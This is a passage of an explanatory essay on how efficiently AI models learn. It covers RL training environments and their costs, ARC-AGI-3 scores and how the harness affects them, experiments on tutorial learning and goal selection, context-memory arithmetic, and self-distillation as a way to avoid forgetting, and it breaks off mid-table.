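Choosing a $20,000 copy would save only 14%, which isn't worth it if the model learns things from the cheaper copy that don't work in Excel. The 160,000 attempts are also far more practice than people get. The secretarial students needed at most about 340 corrections to become much faster with a text editor. But they were learning one basic skill, while the company is buying 500 spreadsheet tasks and probably wants expert reliability.

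Estimates of total spending vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. The investment firm Wing VC, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and that this will likely grow three to five times in 2026. Even if Anthropic now spends $90 million, five times that would be $450 million, less than half the amount it reportedly discussed. Both figures are small beside the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. Whether the purchases make sense also depends on how widely companies can reuse the resulting skill.

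### Why a task has to be replayable

Dwarkesh Patel says that models have improved much more slowly at operating computers than at coding and mathematics, even though it is easy to check whether a pivot table is correct or an online order went through. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that for models to improve quickly at a task, it also has to be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts at once from the same starting point.

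GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average, which is fair only if all the attempts faced the same situation. Suppose eight agents try to book a room on a real hotel website, and the fourth books the last room. The fifth then fails whatever it does, and training discourages its actions even if they were right. A copy of the website can offer every agent the same rooms. It also avoids real websites' attempts to keep agents out. Amazon, for example, has blocked most AI agents and sued the company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

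Code is much easier to replay because a developer can copy a whole project and run its tests. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that started with 450,000 proposed code changes on the website GitHub and produced 21,336 usable tasks. Paying people to write that many tasks at $1,000 each would cost about $21 million. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train one of its models. Nobody can collect ready-made copies of Salesforce or an accounts system like this, which supports Dwarkesh Patel's explanation.

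But it may not be the main cause. He gives no measurement of how slowly computer use has improved, and he mentions two other possible causes: models see much less good visual material than text during pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of their limited context.

Spreadsheets could help separate these causes, because a developer can already package a spreadsheet program and run it as often as it likes. If a lack of replayability is the main obstacle, models should learn to click through spreadsheets much faster than through live websites. A developer could also train one model to build pivot tables by clicking and another to build them by writing code, using the same files and grader. Both tasks would be equally replayable, so a large difference in learning speed would suggest that models have trouble seeing and using the screen. Dwarkesh Patel reports neither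 comparison. Replayability is clearly useful for current training methods, but his essay does not show how much of the delay is due to a lack of it.

He expects the problem to ease for computer use once AI can write accurate copies of programs by itself. The complaints about buggy AI-written copies suggest that suppliers' AI could not yet do this when Barber and Denain spoke to them. He is more concerned about work that nobody can copy, such as building a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. Such work may take years to produce a result, and nobody can go back and change one decision. Even in the expense example, a developer could copy the program but would have trouble copying the accounts department's unwritten rules. Models need to replay a task thousands of times because their sample efficiency is low.

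### Better data or better models

Millidge argues that forecasters overstate how much AI progress comes from better learning methods. They usually attribute whatever more computing power doesn't explain to "algorithmic progress", but he thinks much of it comes from better data. He says Qwen3 has nearly the same design as the much older Llama 2 but performs far better, mainly because its developers trained it on more text that was closer to what the tests measure. He thinks even the success of reinforcement learning depended partly on data, because earlier training had to make models good enough to succeed sometimes.

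He based this judgement on experience, without detailed evidence, and suggested testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of computing. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and his collaborators reported an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public collection of text and one published training recipe, which included the model's design and the method for adjusting its weights. They trained a model with every combination of recipe and text, then tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, most of them multiple choice.

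They measured how much less computing a newer recipe or text collection needed to match the 2019 version. At the largest scale they tried, better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these gives a factor of 44, but they separately estimated that changing both together cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, so the gains seem to overlap.

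The result supports Millidge for small models trained on web text. The study's largest training runs used about 10¹⁹ calculations, around a millionth of what companies use to pretrain a leading model. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful selection probably helps them more than it helps large ones. Many improvements in model design also serve mainly to keep very large training runs from failing, so a small experiment shows little of their benefit. Some of the comparisons relied on extrapolation, and the researchers could tune each recipe only to a limited extent.

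They also left out the material that Millidge considers especially important, such as worked answers from paid experts and copies of websites. Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of gains came from later training. If so, much recent progress falls outside the experiment. But those gains came from both new training methods and new tasks, and do not show which contributed more.

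The 3.7-fold gain from better recipes also gives a rough idea of how much sample efficiency has improved. If a developer divides that saving equally between parameters and tokens, six years of published improvements to models roughly halved the text needed to reach a given score in this small experiment, to about 1.9 times fewer tokens.

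## Testing whether a model can learn an unfamiliar tool in one session

Slow training matters less if the finished model can learn a new program in one session. Measuring this takes care, because an agent can do well in its first session with an expense program, for example, without learning anything. It may have practised on a copy during training, or it may click on everything until something works.

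### A fair test with one new program

A tester comparing how an AI agent and office workers learn an unfamiliar tool could start with an expense program released after the model's training ended. Otherwise, the model might have seen the manual in training. Help pages and trial versions can appear online months before a release, so she would also ask the agent how the program works before giving it the manual. If it answers correctly, she would change some of the rules or find another program.

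The workers and the agent get the same manual and the same first report to file. If the agent also got a technical description of every button, its faster result might come from better instructions. Both must also be able to remember what they have done and thought since the session began, because an agent that loses its plan after every click will look like a slow learner even if it isn't.

Prior experience is the hardest condition to match. An accountant who has used five expense programs will learn a sixth easily, and so will an agent that has practised on copies of 500 such programs. The tester can recruit some workers who have used similar software and others who know the job but haven't used such software. She can ask the developer what the agent practised on, but the developer may not tell her. She can also add test programs with increasingly unusual controls. A learner that relies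 on new programs closely resembling earlier ones should do much worse as the controls become stranger.

She then counts each learner's actions and errors until they reach a fixed standard, such as three reports in a row that the accounts department accepts. If she counted only finished reports, an agent that completed them by trying every menu would get full marks. She counts errors separately because one payment to the wrong person costs a firm more than a hundred harmless clicks. She also has to include the workers who give up, or the human figure will cover only those who succeeded.

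The last step is a second report that requires something the first one taught. Say the accounts department rejects the first report because the hotel tax is not on its own line, a rule the manual leaves out. The second report contains a hotel bill from another country. A learner that got through the first report by luck will probably make the same mistake again. Because the second report might just be easier, some workers and some fresh copies of the agent should do it without having done the first. The tester can then calculate

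saving = 1 − (actions with the first report behind them ÷ actions without it)

In an invented example, workers might need 80 actions to produce the second report if they had not done the first and 40 if they had, which is 50% fewer. The agent might need 50 and 45, which is 10% fewer. The agent starts out better at using the program, but the workers learn more from the first report and then need fewer actions than the agent on the second.

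### Games that come without instructions

The benchmark closest to this test is *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of 135 puzzle games built by the ARC Prize Foundation, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols to limit the use of prior knowledge. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones, so the game also tests whether the player can apply that learning to a new task.

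Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished the first time they encountered it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A model that scores 100% therefore does much better than the average tester.

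The scoring rule gives more detail than the simple squared ratio described earlier. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official formula for a completed level as

level score = min(1.15, (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)²)

An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the next two, and never finishes the last:

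(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 ≈ 32%

Squaring the ratio gives blind search a low score. Testers also stop an agent on a level once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline, so a level finished right at that limit scores 4%. The score cap hides most of the advantage of an agent that needs far fewer actions than people, so *VISTA* also reports total actions.

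Scores on the games reserved for testing commercial models rose quickly during 2026. The table gives results on the standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
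| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

An agent that completed only the easy first level of every five-level game, using as many actions as people do, would score 6.7%. The March models must have failed most of these first levels or needed far more actions than people.

Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a run with these features needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model had worked out the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

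Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. In them, it invented a shorthand for where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate trial where it could also write and run code, it wrote a route-finding program for a maze game, then added rules for fighting guards and a model of how patrols moved. It built up its knowledge of the game from its own experience, while its weights stayed fixed.

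### What the harness changes

Much of the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what the model is allowed to remember. OpenAI examined this in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After each move, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its visible reply. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The model could see many of its past moves but not the plans behind them, so it repeatedly had to work out the game again.

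OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced the dropped history with summaries, a method called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. Its weights had not changed, so the standard harness had made the model look like a much slower learner than it was.

ARC Prize then ran Astra with both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before answering. The results at three of these settings show the pattern.

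| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with OpenAI's features and no reasoning beat Astra with the standard harness and maximum reasoning by 34 points. This is a little puzzling, since a model set to do no private reasoning should have little reasoning to keep. ARC Prize doesn't break down how much each feature contributed. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses, and with the same harness the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%.

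Which score is fairer depends on the purpose. The standard harness runs every company's model the same way, which suits a ranking. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, told The Decoder that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. The higher score seems the better guide to whether a model can learn a tool in one session, because employees remember their plans from one click to the next and a firm would not buy an agent that didn't.

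Even with equal memory, models and human testers work under different conditions. Human testers had no scratch pad. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted and $5 for each one solved. The scoring rule also counts moves but not thinking, so a model can compare many plans before each move. Byrnes's objection to leaving out imagined practice applies here too. But a manager who mainly worries about mistakes in a live system would still be right to count only the real moves.

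### Whether the games were unfamiliar

A model can be new to a game but have trained on thousands of similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention the benchmark. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show whether Google deliberately trained the model for the benchmark or merely collected puzzles that were widely available online.

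To make such preparation less useful, the foundation kept 110 of the new games private and gave them different rules and layouts from the public ones. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still generate thousands of games with the same grid and controls and train a model to explore them. When Opus 5 made its large gain in July, The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not explained it, and suggested targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes. This is a guess about one company, and the scores alone cannot confirm it.

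An experiment with harnesses shows that preparation can help much more with some games than with others. Researchers designed a harness while looking at three of the public games, and the foundation then tested it on the others. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. If training on lookalike games works the same way, it should help greatly with some private games and hardly at all with others. Astra's near-perfect score across 55 games fits better with a skill that covers the whole format, though it doesn't show how far that skill extends beyond coloured grids.

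Some of the early difficulty may have come from the grid format rather than from learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. The preview version of the same model had scored 0.40% on the private grid games. The comparison is imperfect, because the text versions could not copy the spatial puzzles exactly and the public games are easier than the private ones, but it suggests that seeing and imagining the grid was a large part of the problem. The foundation disagrees, because the harness that reached 97.1% used the same grids. But that harness let the model process the grids with code, which may have made up for weak vision.

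In office software, an agent may fail because it can't learn the tool or because it misreads the screen. A tester could separate the two problems by giving screenshots to one copy of the agent and a text description of every button to another. If only the second copy learned the hotel-tax rule, the first would need better vision, and more practice at learning would not help it much.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of earlier models, claims that the games, like real-world tasks, require a model to handle novelty and ambiguity, plan, and adapt. After Astra's result, the foundation put more emphasis on the games' limits. They have fixed rules and definite endings, and they lack the complexity of the real world. An expense program has fixed rules too, but the accounts department may make an exception for the sales director that the program doesn't show.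 The best evidence so far shows that a leading model can learn a small, closed system in one session with fewer actions than a typical person, but it doesn't prove that the model would learn an office job as quickly.

### From games to office programs

OpenAI advertises Astra as "the world's best computer use model", but using computers well is different from learning quickly. Benchmarks such as OSWorld 2.0 give an agent tasks on a computer. If the agent practised on the same programs in training, a high score reflects that practice as well as anything it learned during the test. A researcher could use the benchmark to test learning only if they knew which programs the developer had left out of training.

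Full-completion and partial scores should also be reported separately. Suppose an agent has to file ten expense reports, each with five steps, and it always gets the first four steps right but never submits the report. It earns 80% if the benchmark gives credit for each step and 0% if only finished reports count. The partial score helps a developer find what is missing, but an employer who wants the reports filed needs the full-completion score. The partial score can also rise entirely because of steps that the agent already knew from other programs.

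Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, tested more directly whether a model can learn about a real program. They gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 16 tutorial videos on four features of Adobe Photoshop 2026, without changing its weights. Their system first wrote questions based on the videos and kept those a model could not answer unaided. It then wrote a textbook about the program and rewrote the chapters behind each wrong answer, keeping a revision only if it led to more correct answers. To answer a new question, the model read the table of contents and opened the few chapters that seemed most relevant.

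On 55 multiple-choice questions from videos it had not seen, the model's accuracy rose from 21.2% without notes to 49.7% with the textbook. The best rival method, which looked up captions and transcripts, reached 38.8%. Accuracy was 98.7% on the questions the system had used to improve its textbook. A test therefore needs a second task, because a learner can master its lessons and still miss half the questions in another lesson on the same features.

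The model's starting score was low, so it probably didn't already know most of the answers. But answering questions about Photoshop is easier than using it. An agent that knows which tool removes a lamp post may still select part of the sky by mistake. Progress was also uneven, with accuracy on the new questions at 40.0% after eight videos, 35.8% after twelve and 49.7% after sixteen. These averages are based on only 55 questions.

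The researchers also tried the method on chess openings, where they could check whether the textbook changed how the model played. They had GPT-5.2 play against a copy of itself that could consult the textbook. After three moves from a set position, a chess program judged the copy with the textbook to be ahead in 69% of games. That share fell to 62.5% after five moves. This suggests the textbook helped the model choose better moves, at least for the first few moves.

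Zhao and colleagues watched the chess videos and took the test themselves. They did better than the model and found that a handful of videos was often enough, sometimes a single good one, while the model kept improving with up to 48 videos. They had designed the study, and they describe their own results only as a rough reference. The difference would be worth measuring properly with office workers who had never used Photoshop.

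### Choosing what to practise

Someone learning a new program without a tutorial has to choose what to study, and those choices can determine how much they know by the end of the session. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of 175 people with those of five language models in a game about brewing potions.

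Each of the six potions had a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a certain order. After a short practice, players had 144 turns in which they chose a potion, tried a recipe and found out whether it worked. They then took a surprise test on all six potions. The models played in text and could see the record of every earlier turn, including during the test. The table leaves out one model that other researchers had trained specially on psychology experiments.

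| Player | Correct in free practice | Correct in the test | Chose the same potion as the turn before |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |

In practice, GPT-5 found one easy potion and kept making it. In the typical run, it then got 17% of the test right, or one potion in six. This looks like forgetting, but GPT-5 could still read every recipe it had tried. People made more mistakes than GPT-5 in practice because they kept moving on to potions they had not solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro also kept moving on and beat them, so current training methods can produce a model that explores well.

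The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Asking it to think step by step raised its test score only to 32%, because it kept repeating one potion. Replacing the potions with invented words made little difference. GPT-5.4, playing on a website like the one people had used, did worse, scoring 27% in practice and 18% in the test. It tended to repeat its choices even when they had failed.

Most of the people learned several recipes even though, like GPT-5, they had not been told about the test. GPT-5 made a potion successfully 144 times, which is arguably a reasonable way to play a game about making potions. In an office, the habit of repeating what works would matter when an agent had learned one way to file a taxi receipt and then faced its first hotel bill. But people at work are less curious than the people in this experiment. Rieman's volunteers seldom explored a program without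 a task in mind. A tester should therefore compare agents with employees who have work to finish as well as with people who are free to play.

### Learning from one example

The biologist's colleagues can correct her in a few words because she works out how far a correction applies. If the accounts department rejects a hotel bill, an employee has to decide whether the rule about tax covers only that bill, all hotel bills, or restaurant bills as well. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, studied this kind of judgement using numbers. People and models saw one to four numbers from a hidden category and judged which other numbers from 1 to 100 belonged to it.

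After seeing only the number 10, people thought other multiples of 5 or 10 and numbers close to 10 might belong with it. OpenAI's o1-mini mostly accepted only 10 itself. Its answers became more like people's as it saw more examples. After four, its answers and people's were about equally close to those of a mathematical model of good guessing.

That model weighs each possible category by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it explains the examples:

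P(category given examples) ∝ P(examples given category) × P(category)

If someone draws an example at random from a category, smaller categories explain it better. The number 10 has a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn from the ten multiples of 10 up to 100, but it is certain to be drawn from a category that contains only 10. A learner that picks only the best explanation therefore settles on "just 10" and accepts no other number. People behave as if they also consider that "just 10" would be a strange category, and they average over several possibilities. Bazigaran and Sohn found that o1-mini's answers matched a learner that picks the single best explanation more closely than one that averages. The examples 10, 20 and 30 rule out "just 10", so even a learner that picks only the best explanation has to generalise.

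The result is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because one number fits many categories and a cautious answer cannot be wrong in the way a wrong recipe is. The prompt also pushed the model towards a direct yes or no, and o1-mini is a small model from 2024. The expense test would be more useful for a newer model, because the second hotel bill has a right answer. An agent would fail on that bill if it had learned only that the first one needs a separate tax line, and it would fail on a taxi fare if it had learned that every receipt needs one.

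### Whether practice on many tasks teaches a model to learn

Gemini 2.5 Pro's exploration and Astra's notes look like general learning habits, and the main dispute is whether RLVR can produce them. Amodei's case for variety depends on what training rewards. A model that practises on one expense program thousands of times can succeed by memorising where the buttons are. Memorised positions don't help if it practises on thousands of different programs and sees each only a few times, but reading the manual and checking the result of each click helps with all of them. Training should then strengthen those habits, and the model should use them on programs outside the training set.

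Astra is the strongest evidence for this view. In OpenAI's announcement, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, praised Astra's ability to solve new environments and "how efficiently it learns to do so". However, OpenAI has an interest in quoting praise, and Astra's result would be stronger evidence if the company published which games and programs it trained Astra on.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, made the opposing case to Patel in November 2025. He said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but Sutskever thinks models are like the first, with even more practice. As an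 everyday example, he described a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then brings back the first bug when the user complains.

He suggested that developers make this worse by taking ideas for RL environments from the benchmarks they want to do well on, so scores rise faster than usefulness. He also thought evolution was unlikely to explain human skill at mathematics and programming, since both are too recent for people to have inherited much knowledge of them. Like Byrnes, he concluded that people probably have a better way of learning.

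The student comparison is a persuasive description, but it does not measure anything. The second student may have studied mathematics for years before her 100 hours, so counting only those hours is like counting a teenager's driving lessons and ignoring her childhood. Sutskever also spoke ten months before Astra overtook the human baseline on games that ARC Prize had kept private. Someone who shares his view can reply that developers would imitate a public benchmark in training. Without the training data, outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

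In the spring, the ARC Prize Foundation took a position close to Sutskever's. It argued that reasoning models can automate work only where they already know enough about the subject and a program can check the answers exactly, while people's reasoning is not tied to their knowledge in this way. The claim about people is too strong, since the players in Dubey and colleagues' study slowed down greatly without familiar cues. Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics training had mixed effects, but their results do not settle the dispute either, because Amodei's claim is about practice in many subjects.

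A developer could test this directly by training three copies of one model, the first on 1 program, the second on 10 and the third on 100, with the same total number of rollouts for each copy. It would then measure how many actions each copy needed to become competent at 20 programs that none of them had seen, half similar to the training programs and half very different. Comparing the copies with the original model, which had none of this extra training, would show whether practice had helped at all.

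If practice on more programs reduced the number of actions even for the very different ones, Amodei would be right that variety teaches a model to learn. If it helped only with the similar ones, the benefit would be useful but limited to programs that resemble those practised, more like what typists gained from a second line editor. If all three copies learned no faster than the original, Sutskever's student would be a fair comparison. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a simple copy of a website costs $20,000, so 120 such programs would cost $2.4 million before any computing or tasks. A leading company can easily afford that.

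The answer would also affect what Patel can infer from the companies' spending on RL environments. If varied practice helps a model learn unfamiliar programs faster, companies could be buying these environments because they expect human-like learners soon.

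## Making what was learned last

An agent that learns an unfamiliar expense program in one morning still has to remember it next month. By then it should also know which suppliers send wrong invoices, who can approve a late claim and how the finance director likes her summaries. Patel notes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that people often say a new employee takes six months or more to become worth her salary.

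Developers have four main ways to make the learning last.

| Method | What it keeps | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context | The whole record of the work | Memory that grows with every token | The model gets worse at using a very long record |
| Written notes | Whatever seemed worth writing down | Very little | The notes omit something important, or the skill is hard to put into words |
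| Weight updates | A change in how the model behaves | A training run | Older skills get worse, or one job supplies too little data |
| Simulated practice | A change in behaviour, learned in a copy of the workplace | Building the copy and practising in it | The model learns the copy's mistakes |

### Keeping the whole record

The simplest method is never to end the session. Amodei thinks broad knowledge and in-context learning may be nearly enough for AGI. For that to work, the context window (the amount of material a model can take in at once) would have to hold everything a person learns on the job. If an employee needs six months to learn a job, a developer could try to fit six months of work into the window. By January 2026, several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

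How much experience a million-token window holds depends on the form of the experience. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour and 1.3 tokens per word, it holds about 385 hours of reading and conversation, or nearly ten working weeks. But it would hold only about an hour of watching a screen, because video takes about a million tokens an hour.

The main cost is memory. For every token in its context, a model stores numbers called keys and values, which it uses when later tokens refer back to that one. Patel takes Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, as his example. It has 80 layers, each storing 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each key or value consists of 128 numbers of 2 bytes:

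80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB per token

1 million tokens × 320 KB = 320 GB

1,000 working hours of video × 1 million tokens an hour × 320 KB = 320 TB

The model's weights take up 140 GB. A million tokens of context need more than twice that much memory, and six months of video would need over 2,000 times as much as the weights. Six months of words alone would come to 2.6 million tokens, or about 830 GB. Each employee's agent would need its own store.

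Newer designs can reduce every number in the first line of that calculation. A model can share keys and values more widely, compress them, store them less precisely, or keep the full record in only some of its layers. If a design used 1 byte per number and kept the full record in one layer out of four, the 320 TB would fall to 40 TB. Patel also mentions compaction and sparse attention, in which the model uses only part of the record at each step. A developer could save even more space by dropping most of the video, since an office screen hardly changes from second to second. Everything a worker sees would take too much space to store in Llama 3's format, but a well-chosen selection might fit.

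All this memory helps the model learn quickly. During training, Llama 3 70B had to fit 15 trillion tokens into 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 0.075 bits per token. Patel points out that the context stores about 35 million times as much for each token. This compares storage space and doesn't measure what the model learned, but it helps explain why a model can use a fact it has seen once in a session, while it usually needs to see the fact repeatedly in training.

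A long context can also make a model perform worse. Amodei told Patel that this may happen when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. If so, training on longer contexts should help. Patel takes the remark as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't carry over well to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had small models play simple text games without being told the rules and write down what they learned. The share of games the models won rose as the notes grew, then levelled off, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the crowded context. However, they capped the notes at 8,192 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about what a leading model could do with a million tokens of notes.

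### Leaving notes for the next session

A note saying that hotel tax goes on its own line takes about a dozen tokens, and the agent can read it before each report. Claude's memory works roughly like this. According to Transformer, Anthropic stores information from past chats in a separate database, which the model can search while its weights stay fixed.

In his June essay on continual learning, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued against relying on notes. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into one, hearing the result and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next, who has never held a saxophone either. No student would learn to play from reading the instructions, however good they became. Patel thinks users of language models are in the teacher's position, because they can pass on only written instructions.

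He also gives two examples from his own work. When he drafts an essay with a model, its suggestions are bad for the first few paragraphs. They improve after he rewrites some of them, but the model loses what it learned about his style when the session ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary of the earlier session left out the reason for the change.

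Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that better use of existing tools would solve much of this. He suggests that Patel put some of his edited paragraphs into the context at the start, and have the reason for each code improvement written as a comment, where the model will see it before changing anything. Mowshowitz also doubts the saxophone example, because a model can receive hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, build its own tools and retry from exactly the same state as often as necessary. He says he could eventually write a program that made a robot play the saxophone. He guesses that about ten such tricks together would be enough, but he hadn't tested whether the code comments work.

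Neither writer measured anything, and their examples involve different kinds of learning. The hotel-tax rule is a fact, and an agent that can already file reports only needs to be told it, whereas a saxophone student lacks the skill. Notes should therefore work well when the model can already do the work and needs to know how a particular firm wants it done, as in much office work, but less well when it has to learn a new skill. With the Photoshop textbook described earlier, Gemini did much better but still got half the new questions wrong.

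Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts that learning on the job matters but thinks Patel is too pessimistic about changing the weights. In a reply to Patel's essay, he guesses that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would handle the podcast tasks, and that companies haven't made this easy for customers. He thinks people also learn mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he thinks both differences are a matter of degree and are shrinking.

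### Why new training damages old skills

Each skill in a neural network depends on many weights, and many skills share the same weights. If training changes a weight to improve expense reports, it may also change how the model writes code or answers questions in French. The new data contains only expense reports, so training on it doesn't correct these side effects.

IBM describes three main defences against forgetting. Replay mixes old data in with the new, so that the model keeps training on earlier tasks. Regularisation limits changes to the weights that matter most for those tasks, as in DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation of 2017. A third group of methods adds capacity for each new skill. Replay requires the developer to keep suitable old data, regularisation leaves less room for new learning, and adding capacity makes the model bigger.

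Companies often use a version of the third defence called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computing because it freezes the original model and trains only a small set of extra weights. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. *Transformer* compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which can correct recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

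Even if a model could avoid forgetting, its developer would still have to decide what to train it on. Training it to reproduce the record of a session teaches it the wrong clicks along with the right ones. Patel points out that people don't get better at their jobs by memorising a transcript of each day.

### Self-distillation, step by step

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In self-distillation the two start as the same model, but the teacher can also see some helpful material. For the expense agent, on-policy self-distillation would work like this:

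1. The agent finds out about hotel tax during a session, and the developer saves the record.
2. A copy of the model without the record, the student, attempts a similar task.
3. Another copy, the teacher, gets the task, the record and the student's attempt. At each point in the attempt, it calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
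5. After many such attempts, the developer removes the record and tests whether the student still handles hotel tax correctly.

*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) calls a method "on-policy" if the student produces the attempts it learns from and "off-policy" if the teacher produces them.

A common measure of the difference between student and teacher at each token is

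difference = sum over possible tokens of S × ln(S ÷ T)

where S is the student's probability for a token and T is the teacher's. Suppose the choice is between entering the hotel tax with the room price and giving it a separate line. The student gives the separate line a probability of 10%, and the teacher gives it 90%.

Before training: 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 1.76

If the student moves to 60%: 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.31

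Where the record makes no difference, the two copies agree and the measure is zero, so training concentrates on the few choices that the experience ought to change. Training also provides feedback on every token instead of once per attempt. It needs no grader, but that means nothing checks whether the teacher is right. If the agent wrongly concluded from one rejected bill that every receipt needs a separate tax line, self-distillation would make the mistake permanent.

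### What self-distillation has achieved

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) taught a 7-billion-parameter model about natural disasters that happened after its training ended. They started with about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles and generated roughly five times as much text in questions and answers. They then asked the model new questions, some directly about the articles and some indirect, such as which countries had needed international aid in 2025.

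| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article in the context | 91% | 100% |

With self-distillation, the model's weights stored nearly everything it could learn from reading an article. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained one model in turn on answering chemistry questions, using software tools and medical reasoning. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined when training moved to the next, but with self-distillation the model kept all three.

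The method used about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well in context, because otherwise the teacher has little to teach. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, but a 7-billion one did 4 points better and a 14-billion one 7 points better. That trend is encouraging for much larger models. But Shenfeld and colleagues taught the skills from expert examples and left learning from messier material, such as user conversations, to future work.

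Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, had an agent try the same software tasks and text-adventure games several times, with the record of its earlier attempts in its context. They then tried to move what it had learned from these attempts into the model's weights. The last three rows of the table are based on the same experience.

| Method | Software tasks passed | Score in the games |
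|---|---|---|
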